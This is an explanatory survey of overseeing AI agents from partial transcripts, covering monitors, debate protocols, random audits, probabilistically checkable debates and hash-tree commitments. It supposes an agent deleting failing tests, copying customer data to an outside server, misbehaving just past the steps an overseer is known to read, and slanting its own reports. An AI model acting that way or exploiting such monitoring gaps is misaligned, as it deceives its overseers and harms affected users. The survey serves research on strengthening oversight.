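# Overseeing AI systems from partial transcripts: debate, monitors and recursive oversight

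## What does it mean to oversee an AI system from part of its transcript?

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether its answers and behaviour are acceptable. A person may do this, or another model may do it on a person's behalf. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes three occasions for oversight: audits before a model is deployed, monitoring while it runs, and investigations after an incident. Each time, the overseer depends largely on records of what the system did, and often on only a small part of them.

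A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. If a company runs one overnight on its billing software, the log might have 5,000 steps by morning, while the engineer who has to approve the changes has time to read only fifty. At one of those steps, the agent may have deleted a test that kept failing, or copied customer data to a server where it does not belong. Whether the engineer finds out depends on which fifty steps she reads, and therefore on who picked them.

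People who oversee AI systems often read only a small part of the transcripts. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a government team at the UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 logs of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Most logs had between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. The team read a selection of failed attempts by hand, from ten of the 71 tasks, and then used keyword searches and labels from another language model. Developers seem to read less when they use agents at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents run and only skimmed the action logs or the reasoning when they did. The sample is small and twelve of the 17 worked at one company, but they were experienced, heavy users of agents, whom one would expect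 to oversee them best.

### Transcripts, views and protocols

The overseer is the person or model that must make the decision. The transcript is the full record of an interaction: messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and, in a debate, every statement. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) represents the message record as a list in which each message has a sender, a receiver and content.

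A view is the part of the transcript that a participant can see. Participants, including the overseen agent, can have different views of the same transcript. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the software gave an agent its earlier messages at every step but left out its earlier reasoning, so the stored transcript contained reasoning that the agent could no longer read.

As Xu (2026) points out in *The Oversight Gap*, even a complete transcript can't show whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, because that requires comparing two runs. The more basic problem with a partial transcript is that it can leave open questions that the full transcript would answer for anyone able to read it.

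When the engineer has no time to read the transcript, she can give it to a monitor, a model that reads it and flags what looks wrong. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by what it sees, at which points in the transcript it makes an assessment, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. Their scores run from 1 to 10, and a human audit follows once the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more but takes more human time. A monitor is called trusted if the overseer relies on it to read the transcript. It is usually a weaker model than the one overseen, and calling it trusted doesn't guarantee that it reads well.

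Recursive monitoring arranges such readers in layers, and each layer checks reports from the layer below. In the billing case, one model could read the log in blocks of a hundred steps and write a report on each block. A second model could read the fifty reports and write a single page for the engineer.

In other arrangements, AI systems argue before a weaker judge, which acts as the overseer. A protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, who sees what, and how the judge reaches a verdict. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong, while the judge asked it questions. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other. Complexity theorists, who studied such games long before language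 models existed, call the judge the verifier or the referee.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the debate protocol. Two debaters receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. The protocol relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In the billing log example, one debater might say that the agent left customer data alone, and the other might reply that step 3,412 copied the customer table to an outside server, so the judge would have one step to open instead of 5,000.

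### Four reasons why a view is partial

The simplest reason an overseer works from part of a transcript is that the full record is too long to take in, even when nobody hides any of it. The evidence for one decision also tends to be scattered across messages, tool results and files, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. Their example is an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. That may be sensible, but it can change which population the analysis describes, and the user may never notice that the agent made a choice.

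When a transcript is too long to review, a model can condense it. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a writer model turns each agent run into a "ledger", a factual account of the agent's actions without a verdict. A reader model later checks a rule against the ledger alone, so it can't see anything the writer model left out. In one version, the target length for the prose ledger is about 1,100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while the median run in one of the datasets had 27,800.

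A view can also lack a whole channel, usually the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. The tiers of access in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) include the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, and a processed version such as a summary by the model's provider. An overseer who has only the summary can't recover what it omits by spending more time reading. Researchers sometimes remove the channel on purpose. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) score runs from user queries, tool calls and tool outputs, without the agent's internal reasoning. Debate judges can lack this channel too. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues set up, the debaters wrote down their thinking before each argument, but the judge saw only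 the argument.

Sometimes the overseer could see more but chooses to look at only a sample. The overseer can pick the sample at random, as the engineer does by drawing fifty step numbers, or by a rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based version in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited permissions, and a separate agent approves or denies the actions that would cross its boundary. Actions that stay inside the sandbox don't go through this approval.

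Finally, the overseen system itself may select what the overseer sees. This happens every day in software work, when a developer reads a coding agent's closing message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three records of such a session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software writes the log as each call is made.

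In debate, AI systems also choose what the judge sees, but there are two of them and their interests are opposed. Irving and colleagues wanted the protocol to cover questions too large to show to a human, such as one about a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky, so they let the debaters reveal small pieces. They require each revealed piece to be genuine, because two debaters could argue forever over how a coin landed if the coin were never shown. In the web post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the debaters see a whole picture of a handwritten digit and take turns uncovering pixels, six in total, for a judge who sees nothing else. In a version for human players, the debaters may lie in what they say, but any pixel they reveal is genuine. Kenton and colleagues meet the same condition for text with a tool that checks whether a quoted passage appears in the article.

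These reasons often occur together. The engineer's log is too long to read in full, she may have seen only a provider's summary of the agent's reasoning, and the agent's closing message probably influences which files she opens first.

### Who is blind, and who chooses what stays hidden

Suppose the engineer turns her review into a debate. One model defends the claim that the agent handled customer data properly, another attacks it, and she reads at most fifty of the log's 5,000 steps. If the attacker has read the whole log, her limited view may matter little, because the attacker can win by pointing her to the one step that shows a violation. If the attacker has no access to the log, the engineer loses that help. The defender may be able to locate the step, but it would lose the debate by mentioning it. The two cases need different protocols, even though the engineer sees the same claim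 and the same fifty steps in both.

It can also happen that only the opposing debater is unable to see some of the evidence. For example, a judge might be allowed to open a confidential customer file that the opponent may not see. She can then check any claim about the file, but the opponent can't help her work out which claims to check. Both debaters may also have incomplete information. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists a variant in which each debater observes the facts only imperfectly, a limitation that matters most when the answer depends on what some human prefers.

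*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from a judge leaves its reasoning ability intact. An experiment with a hidden article therefore imitates one kind of gap between a human and a much stronger system but leaves out others, such as a gap in mathematical skill. The distinction between missing information and limited ability is less sharp for the debaters. Irving and colleagues remark in a footnote that a model's limited capacity can make a game in which all information is visible behave like one in which some is hidden. For example, a debater that receives all 5,000 steps but can keep track of only 500 is in practice missing some of the information.

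The other distinction is whether the hidden part was final before anyone knew what the overseer would inspect. An agent that supplies each step of the billing log on request can alter the steps the engineer draws, but it cannot do so if the log went into storage at midnight and she draws her step numbers at eight. A commitment is a short code, computed from the hidden record and published in advance, that reveals any later change because the altered record no longer matches it. Nagarajan and colleagues took a similar precaution with their own experiment when they froze the texts of their rules and hashed them (computed such a code from them) before evaluation. A commitment does not guarantee that a record is true, since an agent can just as easily commit to a false log.

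Fixing a record and choosing a view of it are separate acts, and they can happen at different times and in different hands:

| Set-up | Who has read the whole record | Who selects the view, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Random spot check of a stored log | Possibly nobody | Chance, after the log is complete |
| Pixel debate by OpenAI | Both debaters | The debaters, once they know which digit each defends |
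| Article debate by Kenton and colleagues | Both debaters | The debaters, once they know the question |
| Ledger by Nagarajan and colleagues | The writer model, which gives no verdict | The writer model, before it sees any rule |
| Closing message of a coding agent, as in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Possibly nobody | The overseen agent, after the work |

If a writer model selects what to record before it has been given any rule, it cannot slant its ledger towards one, but it may leave out a detail that a later rule depends on.

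### Strategies and guarantees

In game theory, a game has perfect information when every player sees all earlier moves, as in chess. Otherwise it has imperfect information, as in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can always win by taking one stone and then, on the next turn, whatever is left. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. An overseer can use a mixed strategy to decide which steps of a log to read. Picking fifty steps at random gives every step some chance of being read, whereas an AI system that knows an engineer always reads the first fifty can misbehave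 at step fifty-one without her seeing it.

Two more terms, from the theory of proofs, describe a protocol's guarantees. Completeness means that an honest player defending a true claim wins. For example, if the agent left customer data alone, the debater who says so wins. Soundness means that a player defending a false claim loses with at least a stated probability. If the agent copied the data, a debater who denies it loses at least, say, nine times in ten.

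Neither property is useful without the other. A judge who accepts every claim has perfect completeness and no soundness. The engineer's random check comes close to this. If she can recognise a harmful step when she reads one, and rejects the work only if she finds one among her fifty, she will never reject a clean log. But if exactly one of the 5,000 steps is harmful, she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of drawing it, so 99 times in 100 she will accept the false claim that nothing harmful happened.

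However, Irving and colleagues proved that when nothing in a debate is hidden and both sides play optimally, a judge with modest computing power reaches the right verdict, even on questions thought to be far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The engineer sees only one step in a hundred, her debaters may not have seen the rest, and the agent may have influenced which steps she saw, so it is unclear how much of the theorem applies to her case.

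## What do the full-information results on winning strategies promise, and what do they assume?

The theorem is about PSPACE, a large class of yes-or-no problems. Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. Because a machine can overwrite its memory, it can run for a very long time within that limit. A machine with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 different states, about 10^30, before it has to repeat one.

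Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer when both sides play optimally. Their examples include perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and running a physics simulation for exponentially many steps. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that stands in for a person, and the debaters may have unlimited computing power.

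### "There is a move" and "for every reply"

A judge working alone can answer the questions in P. With one adviser, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the adviser says that 300 exams fit into ten time slots without a clash, he can show her the timetable. Problems of this kind make up the class NP.

A single adviser is less useful when the judge wants to know whether an answer is the best one. In an example by Irving and colleagues, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, but the judge can't tell whether a better place exists. If the judge can compare any two destinations, and a second debater, Bob, can suggest another, Alice wins only by opening with the best one. If Bob says Bali, Alice can reply that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can reply that an express service takes two weeks.

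Alice's claim in the two-step game is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means that there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge H accepts Alice's side of the question q. Longer debates add a "there is" for each further move by Alice and a "for every" for each further reply by Bob. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

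This equivalence is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, studied machines whose computation can branch in two ways. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that such machines, limited to polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes the same model as two players with unlimited computing power who argue before a polynomial-time referee. The referee reads the whole exchange, and whichever player is right has a winning strategy. Debates of this kind can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate in turn, storing only the current one.

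The judge gains from this only if PSPACE is larger than P, which would follow from the conjecture that P and NP differ. That conjecture was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of it.

### A debate about counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by asking how many prime numbers there are below some limit. One number is easy to test, but there may be far too many to test them all. Alice states a total and splits it between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits that count again, and they continue until a single number remains for the judge to test.

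There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says seven:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

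The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Putting the extra prime elsewhere wouldn't have saved her, because true counts for both halves would add up to the true total. If the total is false, at least one half must be false, and so must one of that half's quarters. If Alice had said six and split her count truthfully, every half Bob could challenge would have been correct, and so would her claim about the last number.

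Each round halves the range, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds. The judge does some additions and tests one number for primality.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after half the steps and after all of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step that the judge can check. A trillion steps take 40 halvings. Chandra and colleagues used this idea in their proof, where a machine guesses the midpoint of a computation and then verifies each half in the same way.

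### What has to be true for the theorem to hold

In this game, both debaters know the question and see every earlier statement, and the judge sees the whole debate. What the debaters can see affects whether the one defending a true statement wins. Suppose Bob picks 0 or 1, and Alice then wins if she picks the same number. Alice is defending the true statement "For every y there is an equal x," and she wins every time by copying Bob. If Bob hides his number, the statement is still true, but Alice wins only half the time.

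The debaters must also be able to work out the best move. In the prime debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he only guesses, and Alice always puts her whole error into one half, he reaches the false number with a probability of one in 16, which is no better than a random spot check. Working out the answer can take a huge amount of computation. With the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the range. For all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, a debater needs about 10^30 steps, although the judge needs only about 200 rounds. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

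Later theorists have tried to drop the assumption of unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as too strong. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater may be able to produce, with little computation, an argument that an honest one cannot refute in any feasible time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But their results cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading a complete record of polynomial length.

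In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones and loses if Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them. For claims that can be broken down in a way that is less sensitive to such errors, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best plan whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol gave a weaker guarantee. Bob had a winning answer to each dishonest strategy, but that answer could depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

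The theorem also assumes that revealed evidence is genuine. In the prime debate, the judge can test 15 herself, but many disputes depend on facts she can learn only by being shown something. In a debate about how a coin landed, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin, the liar can repeat every argument the honest debater makes with "heads" and "tails" swapped.

However, the judge may need to see very little. In the picture game for human players, the image shows a cat or a dog, and each debater can reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by uncovering it, so leaving it covered concedes that she told the truth. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew how to play. The engineer with the billing log could rely on the same threat of exposure, provided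 that the software wrote the log and neither debater can alter it. If the software never recorded which customer files the agent opened, the log can't expose a lie about those files, and the judge faces the same problem as in the coin example.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the small question at the end, and a single error can be enough to make the result wrong. Suppose she can classify every number up to 100 except 91, which she thinks is prime although it is 7 × 13. There are 25 primes in that range, but Alice can claim 26 by counting 91 and tell the truth about every other number. If Bob directs the judge to 91, she wrongly agrees with Alice, and if he directs her to any other number, Alice is right. The judge therefore accepts the wrong total whenever Alice knows about this error, even though she classifies 99 of the 100 numbers correctly.

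Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judge quality, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave it to experiments to find out whether people are above that threshold. One of their suggestions is to take a majority vote among several judges, but this would correct the mistake about 91 only if most of the judges didn't make it.

### A judge who can follow only three statements at a time

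Even if each step of a debate is easy to check, the whole may be too long for a person to keep in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can understand only a sliding window of three. In theory, she can judge it as well as someone who can understand all 100 at once. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final score, without understanding why the players chose their moves.

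The prime debate also works with such a judge. One window might contain Alice's split of 1–16 into 4 and 3, Bob's challenge to the 3, and Alice's next split into 1 and 2. The judge only has to check that 1 and 2 make 3. In debates where older statements still matter, the debaters can repeat what is relevant each time they speak, so that a false repetition contradicts the statement just before it. The equivalence with PSPACE holds as long as the statements have polynomial size, so they can be long enough to include this repetition. Irving and colleagues add that people may judge less well this way, because it feels less natural than following a whole argument. Their judge also still reads every statement, though never more than three at a time.

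### When each step is plausible but the whole is not

The halving method for simulations works only if each step has one correct result. Suppose a simulation includes 100 coin flips and Alice reports heads every time. Bob can keep halving the sequence by choosing which half to challenge, but the judge finally sees only one flip that came up heads, which is possible, even though the chance of the whole sequence is one in 2^100. If the flips affect later steps, Alice can choose them to reach almost any result she likes.

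Here Bob could object to the share of heads, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that a quantity that reveals a dishonest run exists in general. He could also present a second plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit an honest run. The theorem still holds, because one can fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, so that every step has one correct result. Irving and colleagues thought that practical debaters probably couldn't learn the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment, and left open the search for a natural protocol.

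Brown-Cohen and colleagues later solved part of the problem by taking the choice of noise away from Alice. At each step, she states only the probability of the next outcome. A separate copy of each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the other side can't control the result. Bob can stop at any step to dispute Alice's probability.

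In one example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate can widen the gap. The proof assumes that small errors in the step probabilities change the final probability by at most a fixed multiple, K, of their size. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of samples for the disputed step, far too many for human raters.

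### Can the debaters find the winning strategy?

A winning strategy helps a debater only if the debater can find it. Developers would train debaters, typically by having a model play against a copy of itself, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why such training should settle on optimal play. They describe a cycle that could occur instead, in which both models become honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

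Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied this problem mathematically. They also doubt that even a superhuman system would solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and think its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned. In their model, a Proposer answers a new question in each round and defends the answer, a Responder attacks it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge finds convincing, and they see only her verdicts, never the true answers.

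One of their examples repeats a single question with two possible answers in every round. The Proposer can choose between two arguments. After the first, the judge gives the right verdict whatever the Responder does, while after the second she adopts the Responder's answer. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder then agrees, the judge approves, so the Proposer has no reason to change anything and the mistake repeats in every later round.

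The usual training goal, losing as few rounds as possible in the worst case, doesn't rule this out. The Responder loses every round against a perfect Proposer, so all its strategies are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. Under that goal, the Responder does best by contradicting the Proposer every time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

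Even with this better goal, opposed debaters answer wrongly in half of all rounds in one constructed case, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. In that case, though, the Proposer keeps guessing the answer to a question that the judge's first verdict has already settled. This still counts as optimal because the Proposer's worst case lies with other questions. A Proposer that remembered the verdict would be just as optimal and would also make at most one mistake, so the example exposes a weakness in the training goal more than in opposition itself.

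Their result about fallible judges is more troubling, and it applies even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes with a judge who never errs. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In the proof, the debaters have 4d arguments, at most one of which convinces the judge. If she wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first k times she hears it, the debaters can't distinguish her from a judge whom nothing would convince, so they have to go through the arguments repeatedly to find out. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess and k of these answers are wrong, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes once k is large.

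## Can an overseer judge a long record from a few randomly chosen pieces?

The answer depends first on how many of the pieces are bad. Suppose an agent's log has 1,000 steps, and the overseer reads 50 of them at random and recognises any bad step she reads. If 10% of the steps are bad, the chance that she misses them all is about 0.9^50, so she finds at least one about 99.5% of the time. If only one step is bad, she finds it 5% of the time. To raise that to 95%, she would have to read 950 steps.

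*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to audits in which outsiders question AI researchers about work that AI systems helped to produce. The audits test whether anyone still understands that work. If the researchers would fail a quarter of the audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits, and by the same formula a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 4,600. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for signs of risk as well.

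An overseer who has some idea where to look can do better than chance. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written drafts with planted errors. When the reviewer could look up one line, it picked the defective one in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for a random pick. With three lookups it caught 48% of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. But nobody placed the errors to evade this reviewer, as an AI system could if it knew the reviewer's habits.

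Random samples are much better at measuring how often something goes wrong. In a method from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical model predicts the outcome of every agent run, and people then check a random sample of runs, each drawn with a known probability. The method weights each correction by one divided by the probability that the run would be checked. Suppose the model predicts 30 failures in 1,000 runs, and each run has a one in ten chance of being checked. If people find three failures that the model missed, and no other mistakes, each counts as ten, so the estimate rises by 30 to 60.

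This estimate is right on average even if the model's predictions are poor, but that doesn't help much with a single missed failure. One time in ten, the check counts the one failure as ten. The other nine times, it adds nothing to the estimate and nobody learns that the failure happened.

Sampling therefore fails when one small step decides the outcome, as it would if the agent working on the billing software had copied the customer table just once. Complexity theorists got around this problem for debates by changing how the debaters write the record, so that even a small lie has to alter a large part of it.

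### A debate whose judge skips almost all of it

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates and hears only a few random sound bites. It proves that the voter can still pick the correct winner with near certainty if the candidates debate in a suitable format.

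In their model, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. They take turns writing strings of bits on a shared record. After the debate, the judge reads the question in full, flips some coins, and reads only the bits of the debate that the question and the coins select. What she finds in one place doesn't affect where she looks next.

For a question of length n, the judge flips O(log n) coins, meaning at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of n, and reads O(1) bits of the debate, meaning a number that doesn't grow with n. Twenty coin flips are enough to select one of about a million positions. Condon and colleagues proved that such judges can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same problems that judges who read the whole debate can decide.

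The judge always accepts a true statement if Alice plays well, and wrongly accepts a false one at most half the time if Bob plays well. Ten independent samples from the same debate reduce the chance of this error to less than one in 1,000. In another version, the players hold one debate about the statement and one about its opposite. The judge then never names the wrong winner, but she has to say that she doesn't know with a probability of less than one half.

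Feigenbaum calls it surprising that the judge can ignore most of the moves on both sides and still decide correctly. The result holds even if Bob makes his moves at random.

### How one changed bit alters half a codeword

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, the codeword, in such a way that different messages have very different codewords. One of the codes in the 1995 construction lists, for every possible selection of the message's bits, whether their sum is even (0) or odd (1). A message of three bits has eight such selections. The messages 101 and 100 differ only in their third bit, but their codewords differ in four places out of eight:

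| Bits added together | Codeword for 101 | Codeword for 100 | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | |
| Third | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | 0 | 0 | |
| Second and third | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| First | 1 | 1 | |
| First and third | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| First and second | 1 | 1 | |
| All three | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Half of all selections include the third bit, and the sum changes in exactly those. Any two different messages, however long, likewise have codewords that differ in exactly half of their positions. Comparing the codewords at one random position therefore reveals the difference half of the time, and comparing them at ten random positions almost always reveals it.

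The codewords are very long. A 100-bit message would need one of length 2^100, so Condon and colleagues use this code only for very short strings. They first turn a player's move into a table of values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials have different values at most points, so any change to the move changes most of the table. Then they encode each value in the table with the code above. The length of the final encoding is polynomial in the length of the move, and a string that differs from a codeword in at most one twelfth of its positions can still be decoded correctly.

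However, encoding a log doesn't by itself reveal a harmful step. If an agent encodes a log that contains one, the result is still a valid codeword. It is very different from the codeword for a harmless log, but the engineer has no such codeword to compare it with. She needs a way to tell from the few bits she reads whether the log follows the rule she wants to check.

### From a few moves to a few bits

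Condon and colleagues build this connection in two stages. They begin with a debate in which the judge reads only a few moves in full, and then reduce what she reads to a few bits.

The debate is a game about a logical formula with n variables. Alice and Bob take turns setting a variable to true or false, and Alice wins if the formula comes out true. If each move contained only one value, the judge would need all n moves to evaluate the formula. So in every move, the players repeat the game so far and add their next choice. Once they have set every variable, they repeat the finished game until the last round. The judge reads each player's last move, and if the two moves agree on a finished game, she evaluates the formula.

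A losing player may try to prevent the game from finishing by misquoting the opponent or changing an earlier choice. An honest opponent ignores any version that misquotes her and answers every version in which the other player has changed only his own choices. The moves can therefore turn into trees, with a branch for each version.

If the last two moves share no finished game, the judge picks an earlier round at random and compares it with the end of the debate. An honest player's earlier tree is always part of her final one. If the formula is false and Alice stalls, at most n − 1 of the possible picks would fool the judge. With ten variables and 403 rounds, the judge picks one of 200 rounds, at most nine of which would fool the judge, so the chance of error is at most 4.5%.

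These moves are long, so in the second stage the players write them in the error-correcting code. Alice also gets one extra round at the end to prove that the first-stage judge would have accepted. Her proof uses the format from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, in which a checker reads a fixed number of bits and rejects a false proof with a probability of at least one half.

Alice doesn't know which moves the judge's coin flips will select, so she writes a separate proof for every possible result. With O(log n) flips she needs only polynomially many proofs, while n flips would require 2^n.

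The proofs only work if the moves they refer to are properly encoded, and Bob has a good reason to encode his badly. Alice can therefore complete each proof by showing either that the judge would have accepted the selected moves or that one of Bob's moves among them is too far from any codeword. She also writes her own encoded copy of everything Bob wrote and, for each bit, a short proof that the copy matches. The judge flips her coins, checks the proof the coins select, and compares one random bit of each selected move by Bob with Alice's copy.

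Suppose Bob is honest and Alice misquotes him. Since his move is a codeword, her copy has to be either a different codeword or something far from any codeword. Either way, it differs from his move in a fixed share of the positions, so the chance that the random comparison finds a difference doesn't shrink as the debate gets longer. In an ordinary log, by contrast, the chance of finding one false entry is inversely proportional to the log's length.

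The debate has to be much longer for this to work. If a circuit with s logic gates can judge the ordinary debate, the 1995 approach needs a debate of at least about s^3 bits, even with more modern proofs. For a judge with a million gates, that is about 10^18 bits. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* (2011) gives a shorter construction, with a length of s times a power of log s, and its judge flips only slightly more than log s coins.

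Much of the saving comes from a code for two-way conversations, which lets both sides recover what they said even if an adversary alters a noticeable share of it. With this code, the players no longer have to repeat the whole game in every move. Instead, they hold a short side debate about whether they have followed the code. If the statement is false, Bob can ensure that the transcript differs in a fixed share of its bits from every transcript that would let Alice win. Alice then adds a final proof, as in the 1995 construction. But nobody knew how to decode this code in polynomial time when an adversary causes the errors, so Drucker relies on debaters with unlimited computing power to decode it.

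### Why the record must be final before the draw

Both constructions assume that the debate is over when the judge makes her random choices, and that nobody can change the record afterwards. If Alice could supply each bit on request, the code would be useless, because she could make up bits that pass the check.

One solution is to give the whole record to the judge, but it may be too long to send or too confidential to share. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, used a hash tree instead. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. With a log of eight entries, a commitment by hash tree works like this:

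1. The overseer and the keeper of the log agree on a hash function.
2. The keeper computes a code for each entry, then a code for each pair of neighbouring codes, and continues in this way until a single code remains. This code is called the root.
3. The keeper sends the root to the overseer.
4. The overseer draws an entry at random, say entry 3.
5. The keeper sends entry 3, the code of entry 4, the joint code of entries 1 and 2, and the joint code of entries 5 to 8.
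6. The overseer recomputes the path from entry 3 up to the root. If the result matches the root she received, entry 3 is the one that the keeper committed to.

A log with 5,000 entries needs 13 such neighbouring codes for each entry the overseer opens, or 416 bytes if each code is 32 bytes long. *Right to History* (2026), which applies hash trees to the actions of AI agents, cites a result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

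Hash trees don't make a single bad entry easier to find. In Kilian's protocol, as *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) describes it, the prover commits to a probabilistically checkable proof rather than a raw record, so opening a few positions is enough. According to *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most the error of the proof itself, plus the number of positions the verifier reads times the chance of breaking the commitment. If the verifier reads 50 positions and that chance is one in a billion, the commitment adds at most one in 20 million to the chance of accepting a false claim.

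The protection also depends on the prover having limited computing power. The debaters in the 1995 theorem have no such limits, so they could find two texts with the same code and choose between them after the draw. A commitment can therefore replace a stored record only if the AI system cannot break the hash function.

### Commitments and random audits in current AI systems

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines commitments with random audits to check whether a company that hosts a language model runs the model it advertises. The method divides the model's computation into chunks. The company commits to the values at every boundary between chunks and then has to prove that a few randomly chosen chunks are correct.

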